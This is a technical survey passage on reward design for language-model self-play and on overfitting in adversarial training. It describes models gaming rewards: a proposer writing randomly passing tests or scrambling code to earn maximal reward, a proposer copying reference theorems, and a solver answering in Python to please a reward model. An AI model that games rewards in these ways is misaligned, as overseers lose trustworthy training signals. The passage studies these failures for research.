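Language models can also write levels for a neural network to learn from. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) introduces DiCode, a system that does this for Craftax, a game of survival, crafting and combat. DiCode picks an earlier level, favouring those with high p(1 − p), and a language model rewrites it based on the learner's recent results. The new level might start the learner with better equipment or change the rules of combat.

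DiCode's learner had a mean return of 48.55 on 1,024 new worlds from the ordinary game, compared with 41.59 for the best baseline. The learner spent a fifth of its training on the ordinary game, so the test measures performance on unseen worlds of a familiar kind. Choosing the earlier levels at random instead of by learnability score lowered the return only to 46.44, whereas letting the language model set new goals without changing the worlds lowered it to 42.82. Most of the gain therefore came from changing the worlds rather than from the learnability score. Without the score, though, success in the hardest fights fell from between 11% and 15% to below 1%.

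Mitsides and colleagues also point out a weakness of p(1 − p) when chance affects the outcome. If a level depends on a coin toss, its solve rate stays at 0.5 however much the learner trains, so it keeps the highest possible score of 0.25. They suggest also measuring how quickly the solve rate changes, which would give such a level a score near zero.

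## Setting the reward for a language model that writes training tasks

COvolve and DiCode write levels for games, where the rules determine whether an attempt succeeds. A language model can also write exercises for another language model, but then something else has to mark the answers. The model that writes the tasks is the proposer (some papers say "challenger"), and the model that attempts them is the solver. They can be two separate models, or one model that receives a different prompt for each role. One round of training goes like this:

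1. The proposer writes a batch of tasks.
2. The solver answers each task several times.
3. A checker scores every answer. For code, the checker can be a program that runs tests. For open-ended requests, it is usually a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer.
4. The training code turns the scores into rewards and updates both roles by reinforcement learning.

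The simplest reward for the proposer is minus the solver's mean score. If the solver gives G answers a_j to a task q, and the checker gives each a score R, then

$$V(q) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R(q, a_j), \qquad r_{\text{proposer}}(q) = -V(q)$$

The game is zero-sum, so the proposer, like the adversary that walled off the goal of the maze, gets the most reward for tasks that no solver can do.

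### Language Self-Play

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) used this reward in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, without human-written prompts. The same model proposes and solves the tasks. The proposer's advantage for a task q is the batch average of V minus V(q). If three tasks have mean scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their advantages are −0.3, 0 and 0.3, so the proposer becomes more likely to write tasks like the third.

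Nothing in this reward requires a task to make sense. Kuba and colleagues therefore subtract a KL penalty, which for a sampled task is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q)}$$

Here π(q) is the probability that the current proposer writes q, π_ref(q) is the probability under the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The original model almost never writes strings of random characters, so a proposer that often writes them receives a large penalty. The penalty is 6.9β for a task that the proposer is a thousand times as likely to write as the original model.

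The penalty does much less to discourage fluent requests that nobody could fulfil. After 500 iterations, one of the proposer's tasks was a sensible question about Montessori classrooms. One from iteration 1,000 was a request for a working submarine that can dive to 100 metres on the air in one 12-litre scuba tank, and one from iteration 1,500 was a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The solver's answers describe both requests as extremely or highly challenging, if not impossible. Three examples don't establish a trend, but they fit what we would expect from a reward for low scores.

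Some runs eventually degenerated into nonsense despite the penalty. In the example that Kuba and colleagues describe, the solver caused the problem. It learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not code helped, because the reward model used in that case gave such answers high scores.

To fix this, Kuba and colleagues added a second score, for quality. The original model rates each task and answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, two about the task (such as whether it is clear and specific) and five about the answer. The solver's reward becomes R plus this quality score, and the proposer's becomes −V(q) plus the average quality score. The game is then no longer zero-sum, because both roles gain from clear tasks with good answers. They found that with the quality score, training could continue more or less indefinitely.

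As a side effect, the proposer's new reward is highest for tasks whose answers the reward model rates low and the original model rates high, because the reward model's rating and the quality score largely cancel when they agree. Such tasks may be hard, or the two models may just rate the answers differently.

### What the win rates are measured against

Kuba and colleagues tested the models on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answer with the untrained Llama model's and picked a winner or declared a tie. The untrained model wins, ties and loses equally often against itself, so a win rate of 33%, not 50%, indicates no change.

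| Training | Win rate, starting from the untrained model | Win rate, starting from the model trained on real prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real prompts (Alpaca data) | 40.9% | – |
| Self-play, zero-sum | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

In the first column, all three methods gained about 7 points, and the differences between them are too small to rank them. Self-play without human prompts did about as well as training on human prompts. It still relied on human preferences through the ready-made reward model that all three methods shared.

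The second column gives stronger evidence for the quality score. When self-play continued from the model already trained on real prompts, the zero-sum version lowered the model's win rate from 40.9% to 40.0%, while the version with the quality score raised it to 43.1%. Much of the improvement came from Vicuna, a part of the benchmark with conversational questions, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. Vicuna has only 80 questions, so this is a difference of 14 answers. Results got worse on Koala, which contains typical chatbot requests. The solver adapts to the style of the proposer's tasks as well as their difficulty, and Kuba and colleagues think these tasks were too orderly to resemble what users write.

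### Training the judge as well

A fixed judge also limits how far self-play can go. Once all the solver's answers look equally good to it, the scores no longer tell the solver what to improve. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, therefore train the judge along with the proposer and the solver. The proposer's reward for a well-formed task is

$$r = \max(0,\; 1 - \bar{r} - r_{\text{rep}})$$

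where r̄ is the judge's mean score for the solver's answers, between 0 and 1, and r_rep is a penalty that grows with the share of the batch made up of similar tasks. Malformed tasks get a negative reward.

This is close to the zero-sum reward, but the solver doesn't train on everything the proposer writes. From a large pool of tasks, Chu and colleagues keep those on which the judge's scores for the solver's answers vary most. Suppose the solver's four answers to one task all score 0.2, while its answers to another score 0, 0, 0 and 0.8. The proposer earns 0.8 for either task, but the standard deviation is zero for the first and 0.35 for the second, so the solver is likely to train only on the second. An impossible task, on which every answer is equally bad, can still earn the proposer a reward, but the filter keeps it out of the solver's training. The filter serves the same purpose as p(1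 − p) does for mazes.

The judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it was produced. In the first kind of pair, the solver's answer counts as better than the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver has been trained to answer tasks. In the second, the solver answers a task in parts, the proposer combines them, and the result counts as better than the solver's answer to the whole task at once. Chu and colleagues checked these labels with another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Agreement on the first kind was 87.9% at the start and about 66% later. On the second kind, it was only 21.1% in the first iteration, so most of those labels were wrong. It rose to 70–80% in later iterations, once the solver could do the parts reliably.

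The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base on benchmarks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. R-Zero is an earlier self-play method that treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

| Training | Checkable answers | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero, frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Training with a frozen judge gave most of the gain on both kinds of benchmark. It kept up with full J-Zero, which trains the judge, for about three iterations and then levelled off, while full J-Zero was still improving after ten. Chu and colleagues chose each method's final checkpoint by its scores on these same benchmarks, so all the trained results are somewhat inflated. The comparison changes the judge but not the proposer's reward, so it doesn't show how much the adversarial part contributed.

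### Excluding tasks that the solver never solves

When a program can mark answers right or wrong, the mean score is the solve rate s, and the zero-sum reward is equivalent to 1 − s. The usual correction gives this reward only if the solver succeeds at least once and fails at least once. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes this as a common difficulty reward and takes its baseline from Absolute Zero, an earlier method in which a model sets itself coding tasks.

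Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, use a harsher version for a proposer that plants bugs in real software. The reward is −1 if the bug fails a set of automatic validity checks. A valid bug earns −α if the solver fixes it every time or never. Any other valid bug earns

$$r(s) = 1 - (1+\alpha)s$$

with α = 0.8. A third version comes from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, whose method, PasoDoble, pays 1.1 − s for a maths question, but only if s is above 20%. The table compares these with s(1 − s), which peaks at a solve rate of 50%. It leaves out PasoDoble's separate bonus for diversity.

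| Measured solve rate | Zero-sum, 1 − s | 1 − s, some successes and some failures | Planted bugs | PasoDoble | s(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | excluded | −0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 2/8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| 4/8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 7/8 | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.58 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | excluded | −0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |

The planted-bug reward seems to favour the lowest solve rate above zero. But the proposer can't choose the measured solve rate. It can only choose how hard the bug is, and a very hard bug will usually go unsolved in eight attempts. If the true probability of success is p and the solver makes G attempts, the expected reward for a valid bug is

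$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 1 - (1+\alpha)\big[\,p + (1-p)^G\,\big]$$

The last term is the chance that every attempt fails. Setting the derivative to zero gives G(1 − p)^(G−1) = 1, so with eight attempts the best p is about 0.26, whatever α is. Wei and colleagues' plot puts the peak at around 0.2. With 64 attempts the best p would be about 0.06, so the number of attempts affects how hard the tasks become.

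The same calculation for s(1 − s) gives (1 − 1/G)·p(1 − p), which peaks at exactly 50% for any number of attempts. More generally, a reward of the form s^a(1 − s)^b peaks near a/(a + b), so a designer can set the target success rate by choosing a and b.

### How a proposer can win without teaching anything

All these rewards except the zero-sum one give the proposer a target solve rate. Wei and colleagues point out that a capable proposer could hit the target without writing any useful tasks. If the proposer can write the tests, it can include one that ignores the solver's code and passes at random with the ideal probability, say 26%. The solver cannot change its success rate, so the proposer earns the highest possible reward indefinitely and the solver learns nothing. The level that depends on a coin toss has the same problem, but here the reward encourages the proposer to create such tasks.

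Even if a test must give the same result every time it runs on the same code, its results can be effectively random across different submissions. For example, it can compute a number from the text of the submitted code and pass if the number falls in a certain range. Requiring the original, correct code to pass doesn't prevent this, because the test can include an exception for that code.

Wei and colleagues' own system blocks the random test by fixing the test files. The proposer may use only tests that already exist in the software project, and the system restores the original files before it marks the solver's work. The validity checks also require that:

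- enough tests pass on the original code, and enough of them fail once the bug is in place
- the proposer's second patch, which weakens the tests to hide the bug, makes some of those failures disappear
- undoing the change to any one file makes at least one failing test pass, so that every changed file is part of the bug.

The proposer still writes the script that runs the tests and the parser that reads their output, so these rules may not always stop it from making the results random. Even with fixed tests, the proposer could make the software itself fail at random and then scramble the whole codebase so that the solver can't find the cause. Wei and colleagues think this is hard to prevent as long as the proposer can write arbitrary code.

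The proposer can also stop the solver's progress without controlling the tests, by finding one kind of task whose difficulty is easy to adjust and writing nothing else. Long multiplication is one example, since adding digits makes it harder without limit. Another is a chain of easy tasks, all of which the solver must get right. If the solver succeeds on each part 80% of the time, a chain of six has a solve rate of 26%. When the solver improves to 90%, a chain of 13 brings the rate back to about 25%. The proposer's reward stays near its maximum, but the solver trains on only a narrow range of tasks.

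These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues note that even a very capable proposer may not find them if it has no information about how its reward works. They advise basing tasks on large and varied real data, and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions. In effect, this stops the adversary from fully optimising its reward, a sharp break from the minimax objective, where a stronger adversary is supposed to be better.

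### When the proposer writes the answers too

In PasoDoble, the proposer writes both a maths question and its answer, and no program checks the answer. The solver can then fail because the question is hard or because the proposer's answer is wrong, so rewarding the proposer for the solver's failures encourages wrong answers as well as hard questions.

Zhang and colleagues use the solve rate to separate the two cases. They had GPT-5 mini answer a sample of the questions and compared its answers with the proposer's:

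| Solver's success on the question | Proposer's answer correct |
|---|---|
| 20% or less | 31% |
| Above 20%, but not always | 73% |
| Always | 90% |

Most questions at or below the threshold have wrong answer keys, so giving them no reward removes much of the incentive to write bad keys. But it also rejects the 31% with correct keys, which are probably the hardest useful questions in the set. About a quarter of the questions the solver trains on still have wrong keys.

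Each request to the proposer also includes a passage from a large collection of mathematical text, meant to make its questions more varied and its answers more reliable. This helped the four larger models but not the two smallest, perhaps because those two couldn't answer questions about the material correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that one of the larger models had copied between 40% and 49% of its questions straight from the passages.

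### Whether training the proposer helps

The gain from self-play may not come from the adversarial reward, because a proposer that never learns can still supply new tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested this by freezing the proposer. The table gives the solver's average percentage accuracy on six maths benchmarks. The first column shows its accuracy after a short supervised stage that taught it the answer format.

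| Model | Before self-play | Frozen proposer | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.0 | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.1 | 21.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.2 | 24.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.6 | 36.1 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.2 | 32.7 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.5 | 46.8 | 51.2 |

The trained proposer does better than the frozen one on all six models, by 1 to 4 points. That consistency is good evidence that training the proposer helps. But the frozen proposer alone accounts for half to nine-tenths of the improvement, depending on the model.

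Training a proposer only to write hard questions may be worse than not training it. PasoDoble adds a bonus for questions unlike recent ones and gives no reward for very repetitive questions. On Qwen3-1.7B, removing this diversity reward lowered accuracy from 38.3% to 34.7%, below the 36.1% achieved with an untrained proposer.

Wei and colleagues found even less benefit from rewarding difficulty. Their self-play raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems, and beat training by reinforcement learning on problems written by people. The benchmarks describe each problem in ordinary language, whereas the self-play tasks specified correct behaviour only through tests, so the gain carried over to a new form of task. But when they replaced the solve-rate reward with +1 for a valid bug and −1 for an invalid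 one, the results were almost as good.

They suggest that the solve rate is too noisy a signal. With eight attempts and a true solve rate of 26%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 15 points. The proposer also can't learn from a single number what made a bug hard. The proposer's instructions for creating bugs mattered more. When they only asked for bugs, the proposer tended to make trivial one-line changes, and the solver learned less than when they told the proposer to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes.

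A solver trained on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier self-play did worse than a model trained with full self-play. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of new tasks, because in full self-play the same model also learns from writing bugs, which involves finding tests, running them and working out which code they cover.

### Rewarding learning progress

If difficulty is a poor guide to what a task will teach, the proposer's reward could measure the teaching itself. Su and colleagues do this in EpiGen, which applies the idea behind their data-selection method EpiSelect to generated text. The generator and the learner both start as GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. The generator writes a batch of text, the learner takes ten training steps on it, and the generator's reward is the resulting fall in the learner's loss on an evaluation set:

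$$r_t = L_{t-1}(B) - L_t(B)$$

The evaluation set B contains the new batch and 16 batches drawn from everything the generator has written so far.

Suppose the new batch is random characters. The learner memorises part of it, so its loss on the batch falls from 9 to 8, but its loss on the older text rises from 3.5 to 3.6. A reward equal to the learner's loss would be 9 for this batch. EpiGen's reward is −0.04, because the small increases in loss on 16 older batches outweigh the decrease on the new one.

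Su and colleagues compared EpiGen with a frozen generator and two other rewards. One rewards the generator for text that is easy to predict. The other, NoBuffer, leaves out the older batches. The first column of the table gives the perplexity of the generator's text under the original GPT-2; real web text has a perplexity of 25.4. The second gives the trained learner's perplexity on FineWeb, a collection of real web text, where lower is better. The last gives the learner's average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, after fine-tuning on each task.

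| Generator | Perplexity of its text | Learner's perplexity on FineWeb | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-2) | – | 35.1 | 73.9 ± 1.6 |
| Frozen | 63.1 | 37.7 | 76.0 ± 0.2 |
| EpiGen | 58.2 | 39.4 | 76.7 ± 0.3 |
| NoBuffer | 169.7 | 41.8 | 76.3 ± 0.4 |
| Easy to predict | 5.8 | 48.9 | 75.9 ± 0.3 |

The NoBuffer generator, which Su and colleagues describe as adversarial, drifted towards noise. The paper gives no formula for NoBuffer's reward and describes it in two ways. In the set-up it is a learning-based reward that uses only the current batch, while in the discussion of the results the generator is trained directly on the learner's loss. Either reward could lead to noise. In the example above, a reward equal to the fall in loss on the current batch alone would be 1 for random characters, because the learner can remove a lot of loss by memorising them. The result therefore shows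 the value of measuring progress on other text, but not necessarily how a zero-sum reward based purely on the learner's loss behaves.

The drift did little harm on GLUE, where NoBuffer scored 76.3 and EpiGen 76.7, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. Even the frozen generator reached 76.0, so most of the improvement over GPT-2 came from training on generated text of any kind. On real web text, all the generators made the learner worse, and the frozen one did the least damage. The learning-progress reward clearly keeps the generator's text closer to natural language than the two alternatives do, but the evidence that this produces a better learner is weak.

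The choice of text on which the reward measures progress may matter a lot. Su and colleagues also tried replacing some or all of the older generated text in B with real web text. The more real text B contained, the better the learner predicted web text and the higher its average accuracy on ten other tasks, even though the learner never trained on that text.

### Rewarding alignment with reference tasks

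Measuring progress on a reference set can also guide a proposer that writes problems. SOAR, another 2026 method, trains a copy of the solver on each group of proposed problems and rewards the proposer for the copy's gain on reference problems. This is slow, since every reward requires extra training runs. *CompassPlay* estimates the gain from gradients instead. If g is the gradient of the solver's loss on a proposed task with a correct solution, and g_ref is the gradient of its loss on the reference problems, then a small training step of size η along −g lowers the reference loss by approximately

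$$\eta\, \langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. The inner product also grows with the length of g, so the proposer could raise it by writing tasks with large gradients. CompassPlay therefore divides by both lengths and uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients. For example, let g_ref be (1, 0). A task with gradient (3, 4) has an inner product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, while one with gradient (5, 12) has an inner product of 5 but a cosine of 0.38. The cosine favours the first task because its gradient is closer in direction to g_ref. Tasks that the solver always or never solves get no alignment reward.

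The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on coding tasks that it wrote for itself. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on three coding and five maths benchmarks. In solver-only training, the model still writes the tasks but gets no reward for writing them.

| Training | Coding | Maths | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 | – |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 | 1 |
| Difficulty reward, 1 − s | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 | 3 |
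| Gradient alignment | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 | 3 |

The difficulty reward helped on coding, the kind of task the proposer wrote, but not on maths, which none of the training tasks covered. The maths result is one of the few direct tests of whether an adversarial reward improves performance outside the training domain, but there was only one solver-only run, so a real difference of a point or two in either direction is possible.

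Gradient alignment did better on maths, but its reference set consisted of 32 maths problems, so maths was outside the domain of the training tasks but not of the reward. As in the image experiments where samples of the target guided the adversary, the result suggests that a small reference set can steer self-play towards a known target. It isn't evidence about unanticipated shifts. Even with this guidance, results varied widely between runs, and solver-only training scored higher than gradient alignment (66.1% against 63.3%) on MATH500, the benchmark most like the reference problems.

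The extra gradients also take time to compute. A full run with gradient alignment took 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. When both had used 69 GPU-hours, gradient alignment led by only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on maths. It still used far less compute per step than a reimplementation of SOAR, which took 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps, compared with CompassPlay's 200 steps, and ended with lower accuracy on both coding and maths.

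A reference set can also give the proposer a new way to exploit the reward. In a second experiment, the proposer wrote theorems for the proof checker Lean. Each prompt contained a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the gradient of that proof served as the reference. The easiest way to match the gradient was to repeat the theorem. By iteration 39, 77.5% of the eligible theorems were the originals with only names or spacing changed. In the coding experiment, the proposer never saw the reference problems, so it couldn't copy them.

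Multiplying the reward by a novelty factor, which falls to zero as the new theorem's wording approaches the original's, almost eliminated the copying. With this change, the solver proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems in 150 iterations, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward, and it reached 2,010 with 40% fewer GPU-hours. Rewarding novelty alone led to fewer proofs than rewarding difficulty, so the alignment term did help. However, the final difference of 21 theorems is small, and each of these methods was run only once.

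## Detecting and limiting overfitting to the adversary

A falling loss on the adversary's examples is weak evidence of progress, because the learner may be improving only on the examples this adversary produces. During training, running the same adversary on held-out data helps show whether the learner has memorised its training examples, and running a different adversary helps show whether it has adapted to one search procedure.

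Most experiments on these failures use Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training on slightly altered images, often changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range. Robust error is the error rate on these altered images, and clean error is the rate on unaltered ones. Natural shifts are usually much larger, so the results are better evidence of how adversarial training fails than of how a model will handle such shifts.

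### Memorised attacks

In ordinary training, test error usually keeps falling or levels off, even after a network fits every training example. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that in adversarial training, robust test error starts to rise while robust training loss is still falling. They call this robust overfitting and observed it on every dataset they tried. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4%.

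| Dataset | Pixel limit | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The model learns to resist attacks on its training photographs in ways that don't work on new ones. It can't simply memorise a fixed set of altered images, because the adversary computes new perturbations at every step.

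The simplest remedy is early stopping, keeping the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on held-out images. It reduced robust error about as much as several years of better algorithms had. TRADES, a later method that many researchers considered a substantial advance, had a published robust error of 43.4%, about the same as the original method with early stopping. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES without early stopping, it ended at 50.6%. Smoother learning-rate schedules didn't prevent overfitting, and neither weight penalties nor standard data augmentation beat early stopping. Adding unlabelled images did better at some checkpoints, but the results varied a lot from one epoch to the next.

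The lowest errors in the table are slightly optimistic because they come from checkpoints chosen on the test set. In practice, choosing a checkpoint requires measuring robust error on a separate validation set, since clean error can keep falling while robust error rises.

*Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses distillation and self-training to train the learner partly on another model's graded predictions instead of only on hard labels. In a later comparison on CIFAR-10, this approach, combined with averaging the network's parameters over training, raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.5% and clean accuracy from 87.2% to 88.3%.

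### Catastrophic overfitting to one-step attacks

Taking several gradient steps for every image makes training slow. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one, moving every pixel straight to its limit in the direction that initially raises the loss. The loss along this path might be 0.1 at the original image, 3.0 halfway and 0.1 at the limit. FGSM would then produce the image at the limit, where the loss is 0.1, while an adversary that takes smaller steps can find the point where it is 3.0. Training can produce this shape because it lowers the loss only at the points the adversary generates.

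Catastrophic overfitting differs from robust overfitting because the learner has adapted to the search procedure rather than to the training images. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 model trained on one-step attacks. It classified 79.86% of images correctly under a one-step attack but only 0.12% under a 20-step attack.

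Starting the step from a random point helps only up to a certain perturbation size. The table shows results from *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* by Dong, Yu and colleagues (2024), who measured robust accuracy with a 50-step attack and ten restarts. RS-FGSM starts from a random point, and N-FGSM adds more noise before the step. GradAlign penalises changes in the gradient's direction within the permitted set, which discourages bumps like the one in the example above.

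| One-step training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 10/255 | Robust, 10/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 84.1% | 46.2% | 86.3% | 0.0% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 80.3% | 48.2% | 75.6% | 41.5% | 48 |
| GradAlign | 80.2% | 46.6% | 76.5% | 39.9% | 96 |

Raising the pixel limit makes the learner's task harder, and clean accuracy falls for N-FGSM and GradAlign. It rises for RS-FGSM because the network no longer gives up clean accuracy for robustness. A sudden rise in clean accuracy, or a sudden fall in the adversarial training loss, is therefore a good reason to check for overfitting by running a multi-step attack on a few hundred images.

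A remedy for robust overfitting may not reduce overfitting to the adversary. Dong, Yu and colleagues' method, which trains on a range of adversarial features around each image, reduced robust overfitting in their 200-epoch test. But when added to RS-FGSM at a perturbation limit of 10/255, it left robust accuracy at zero.

### Why resistance to one attack may not carry over

Even a multi-step test can miss a weakness. One model that Dong, Deng and colleagues tested, trained with feature scattering, had 70.9% accuracy under the 20-step attack but 37.5% under an attack on the network's internal features. Both attacks had the same pixel limit, so the difference came entirely from their search methods.

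The limit can also be too narrow. An ℓ∞ limit restricts the largest change to any one value in the image, and an ℓ2 limit restricts the square root of the sum of squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Changing all of them by the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 443/255, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit of 128/255. But the ℓ2 limit allows a single value to change by 128/255, which is 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so the minimax bound for one doesn't cover the changes that only the other allows.

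Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained against both in *Generalist++*. Their method, Generalist, trains a separate network for each type of perturbation and keeps a running average of the networks' parameters. After a warm-up, it periodically copies this average back to all the networks so that their parameters don't diverge too far. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong ensemble of attacks.

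| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.3% | 44.4% | 57.0% |
| Average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 losses | 85.6% | 39.5% | 61.3% |
| Generalist with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 networks | 86.9% | 46.2% | 65.1% |

Training on ℓ∞ perturbations gives considerable protection against ℓ2 attacks, but less than training on both. Averaging the two losses improves robustness to ℓ2 attacks but reduces robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. Generalist improves on both, but it has to train two networks, and some of its gain may come from averaging parameters, which also helps methods that use a single network.

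### Training on a distribution of perturbations

The adversary can also cover more of the permitted set by learning a distribution of perturbations for each image instead of a single one. Dong, Deng and colleagues give it the objective

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p}\big[\ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\big] + \lambda H(p)$$

where p is a distribution over permitted perturbations δ and H(p) is its entropy. Without the entropy term, the adversary gains nothing from variety, because an average loss can't exceed the largest loss. The best p would put all its probability on the worst perturbation, and the method would reduce to ordinary adversarial training.

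With the entropy term and no restriction on the form of p, the best probabilities are proportional to exp(ℓ/λ), for the same reason as with the KL penalty on example weights. Suppose three possible perturbations have losses of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5. At λ = 0, the adversary always uses the first. At λ = 0.5, it uses the three perturbations 54%, 44% and 3% of the time, so the learner also trains on the second, which is nearly as harmful as the first. In practice, the adversary adjusts the mean and spread of a simple distribution by gradient ascent. With five samples per step, this takes about five times as long as the ordinary search.

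Training against a more varied adversary raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the worst of several attacks from 48.3% to 50.6%, with no loss of clean accuracy. The gains on CIFAR-100 and SVHN were 2.6 and 2.2 points. But when Dong, Deng and colleagues used a larger network and a better training recipe that included early stopping, the gain against a 100-step attack was only 0.8 points, compared with 2.3 in the main experiment. Early stopping and a more varied adversary may partly fix the same problem. All the attacks used the same pixel limit, so the experiment tests robustness to new search procedures but not to new kinds of change.

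Dong, Yu and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 images with added corruptions, which is closer to a test of natural shift. It scored 84.2%, compared with 80.5% for TRADES, the method it extends. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 94.2% against 92.4%. The comparison doesn't include an ordinarily trained model, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training itself helped with corruptions.

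### Widening the data for language models

Sometimes the perturbations are varied enough but the examples they start from are not. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) study how to train language models to refuse harmful requests. Earlier methods perturb the model's internal representation of each request in a small, fixed set. The model can learn to resist those perturbations and still fail on natural requests unlike the ones in the set.

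Hu and colleagues used a generative model to produce many natural variants of each training request and applied the perturbations to these variants. They then tested Llama-3-8B with five kinds of attack and counted the test requests on which at least one attack succeeded.

| Training | At least one attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% |
| Perturbations only | 88% |
| Wider data only | 88% |
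| Wider data and perturbations | 36% |

Neither part was enough alone. However, nearly all the benefit of the wider data appeared on one of the five tests, which draws on the same generation method as the new training data. On the other four, training with perturbations alone did about as well as the full method. The experiment clearly shows that wider data can close a known gap, but it gives little evidence about attacks that resemble neither the perturbations nor the generator's output.

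The choice of variants also mattered. The model resisted the hardest test 78% of the time when trained on the 16 most effective variants of each request, but only 39% of the time when trained on the 16 least effective, which seldom caused a failure even in an undefended model. Even training on a single effective variant did better than that, at 46%. Both sets of 16 came from the same generator, so this is fairly good evidence for choosing training examples on which the current model fails.

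### When one wrong label takes most of the weight

An adversary that reweights examples can also concentrate on errors in the data. Suppose a learner has a loss of 0.2 on each of eight ordinary bird photographs, 3.0 on a correctly labelled duck in a wood, and 4.0 on a mislabelled sparrow. With exponential weights and λ = 1, each ordinary photograph gets a weight proportional to 1.2, the duck 20.1 and the sparrow 54.6.

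| Training | Eight ordinary photographs together | Duck in a wood | Mislabelled sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Exponential weights | 12% | 24% | 65% |
| Exponential weights, highest loss discarded | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Exponential weights, two highest discarded | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The sparrow gets 65% of the weight and accounts for 78% of the weighted loss. More data doesn't help if the proportions stay the same, since 100 such sparrows among 1,000 photographs would together also get 65% of the weight. Raising λ to 5 cuts the sparrow's share of the weight to 18%, but it also cuts the duck's to 15%, which removes most of the reason for having an adversary.

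Distributionally and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), a method from 2021, discards the highest losses before applying the worst case. If P is the training distribution and ε is the fraction to discard, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \min_{P'}\; \max_{Q \in U(P')} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

P′ can be any distribution that remains after removing a fraction ε of P, and U(P′) is the uncertainty set around it. The training code repeats the filtering on every batch. For a batch of 100 examples, with ε = 0.05 and a CVaR adversary that uses the worst fifth, it drops the five examples with the highest losses and trains on the next 19.

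This works as intended in the third row of the table, but in the last row it discards one example too many and removes the duck, the only photograph from which the learner could learn not to rely on the background. DORO could also discard the wrong example first. If the learner's loss on the duck were 4.5, the duck would be discarded first and the sparrow kept. On Waterbirds, discarding 5% of the training set would remove 240 photographs, more than four times the 56 that show a waterbird on land. Where group labels exist, discarding the same fraction within each group prevents the filter from removing a whole group, although the filter can still remove the wrong examples within each one.

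Softer versions of DRO also tend to overemphasise outliers. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) finds this problem in its own smooth objective, which doesn't optimise for the worst case directly, and adds a filter modelled on DORO. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises DORO because its algorithm has no convergence guarantee and its filter can fail even at estimating the mean of contaminated data.

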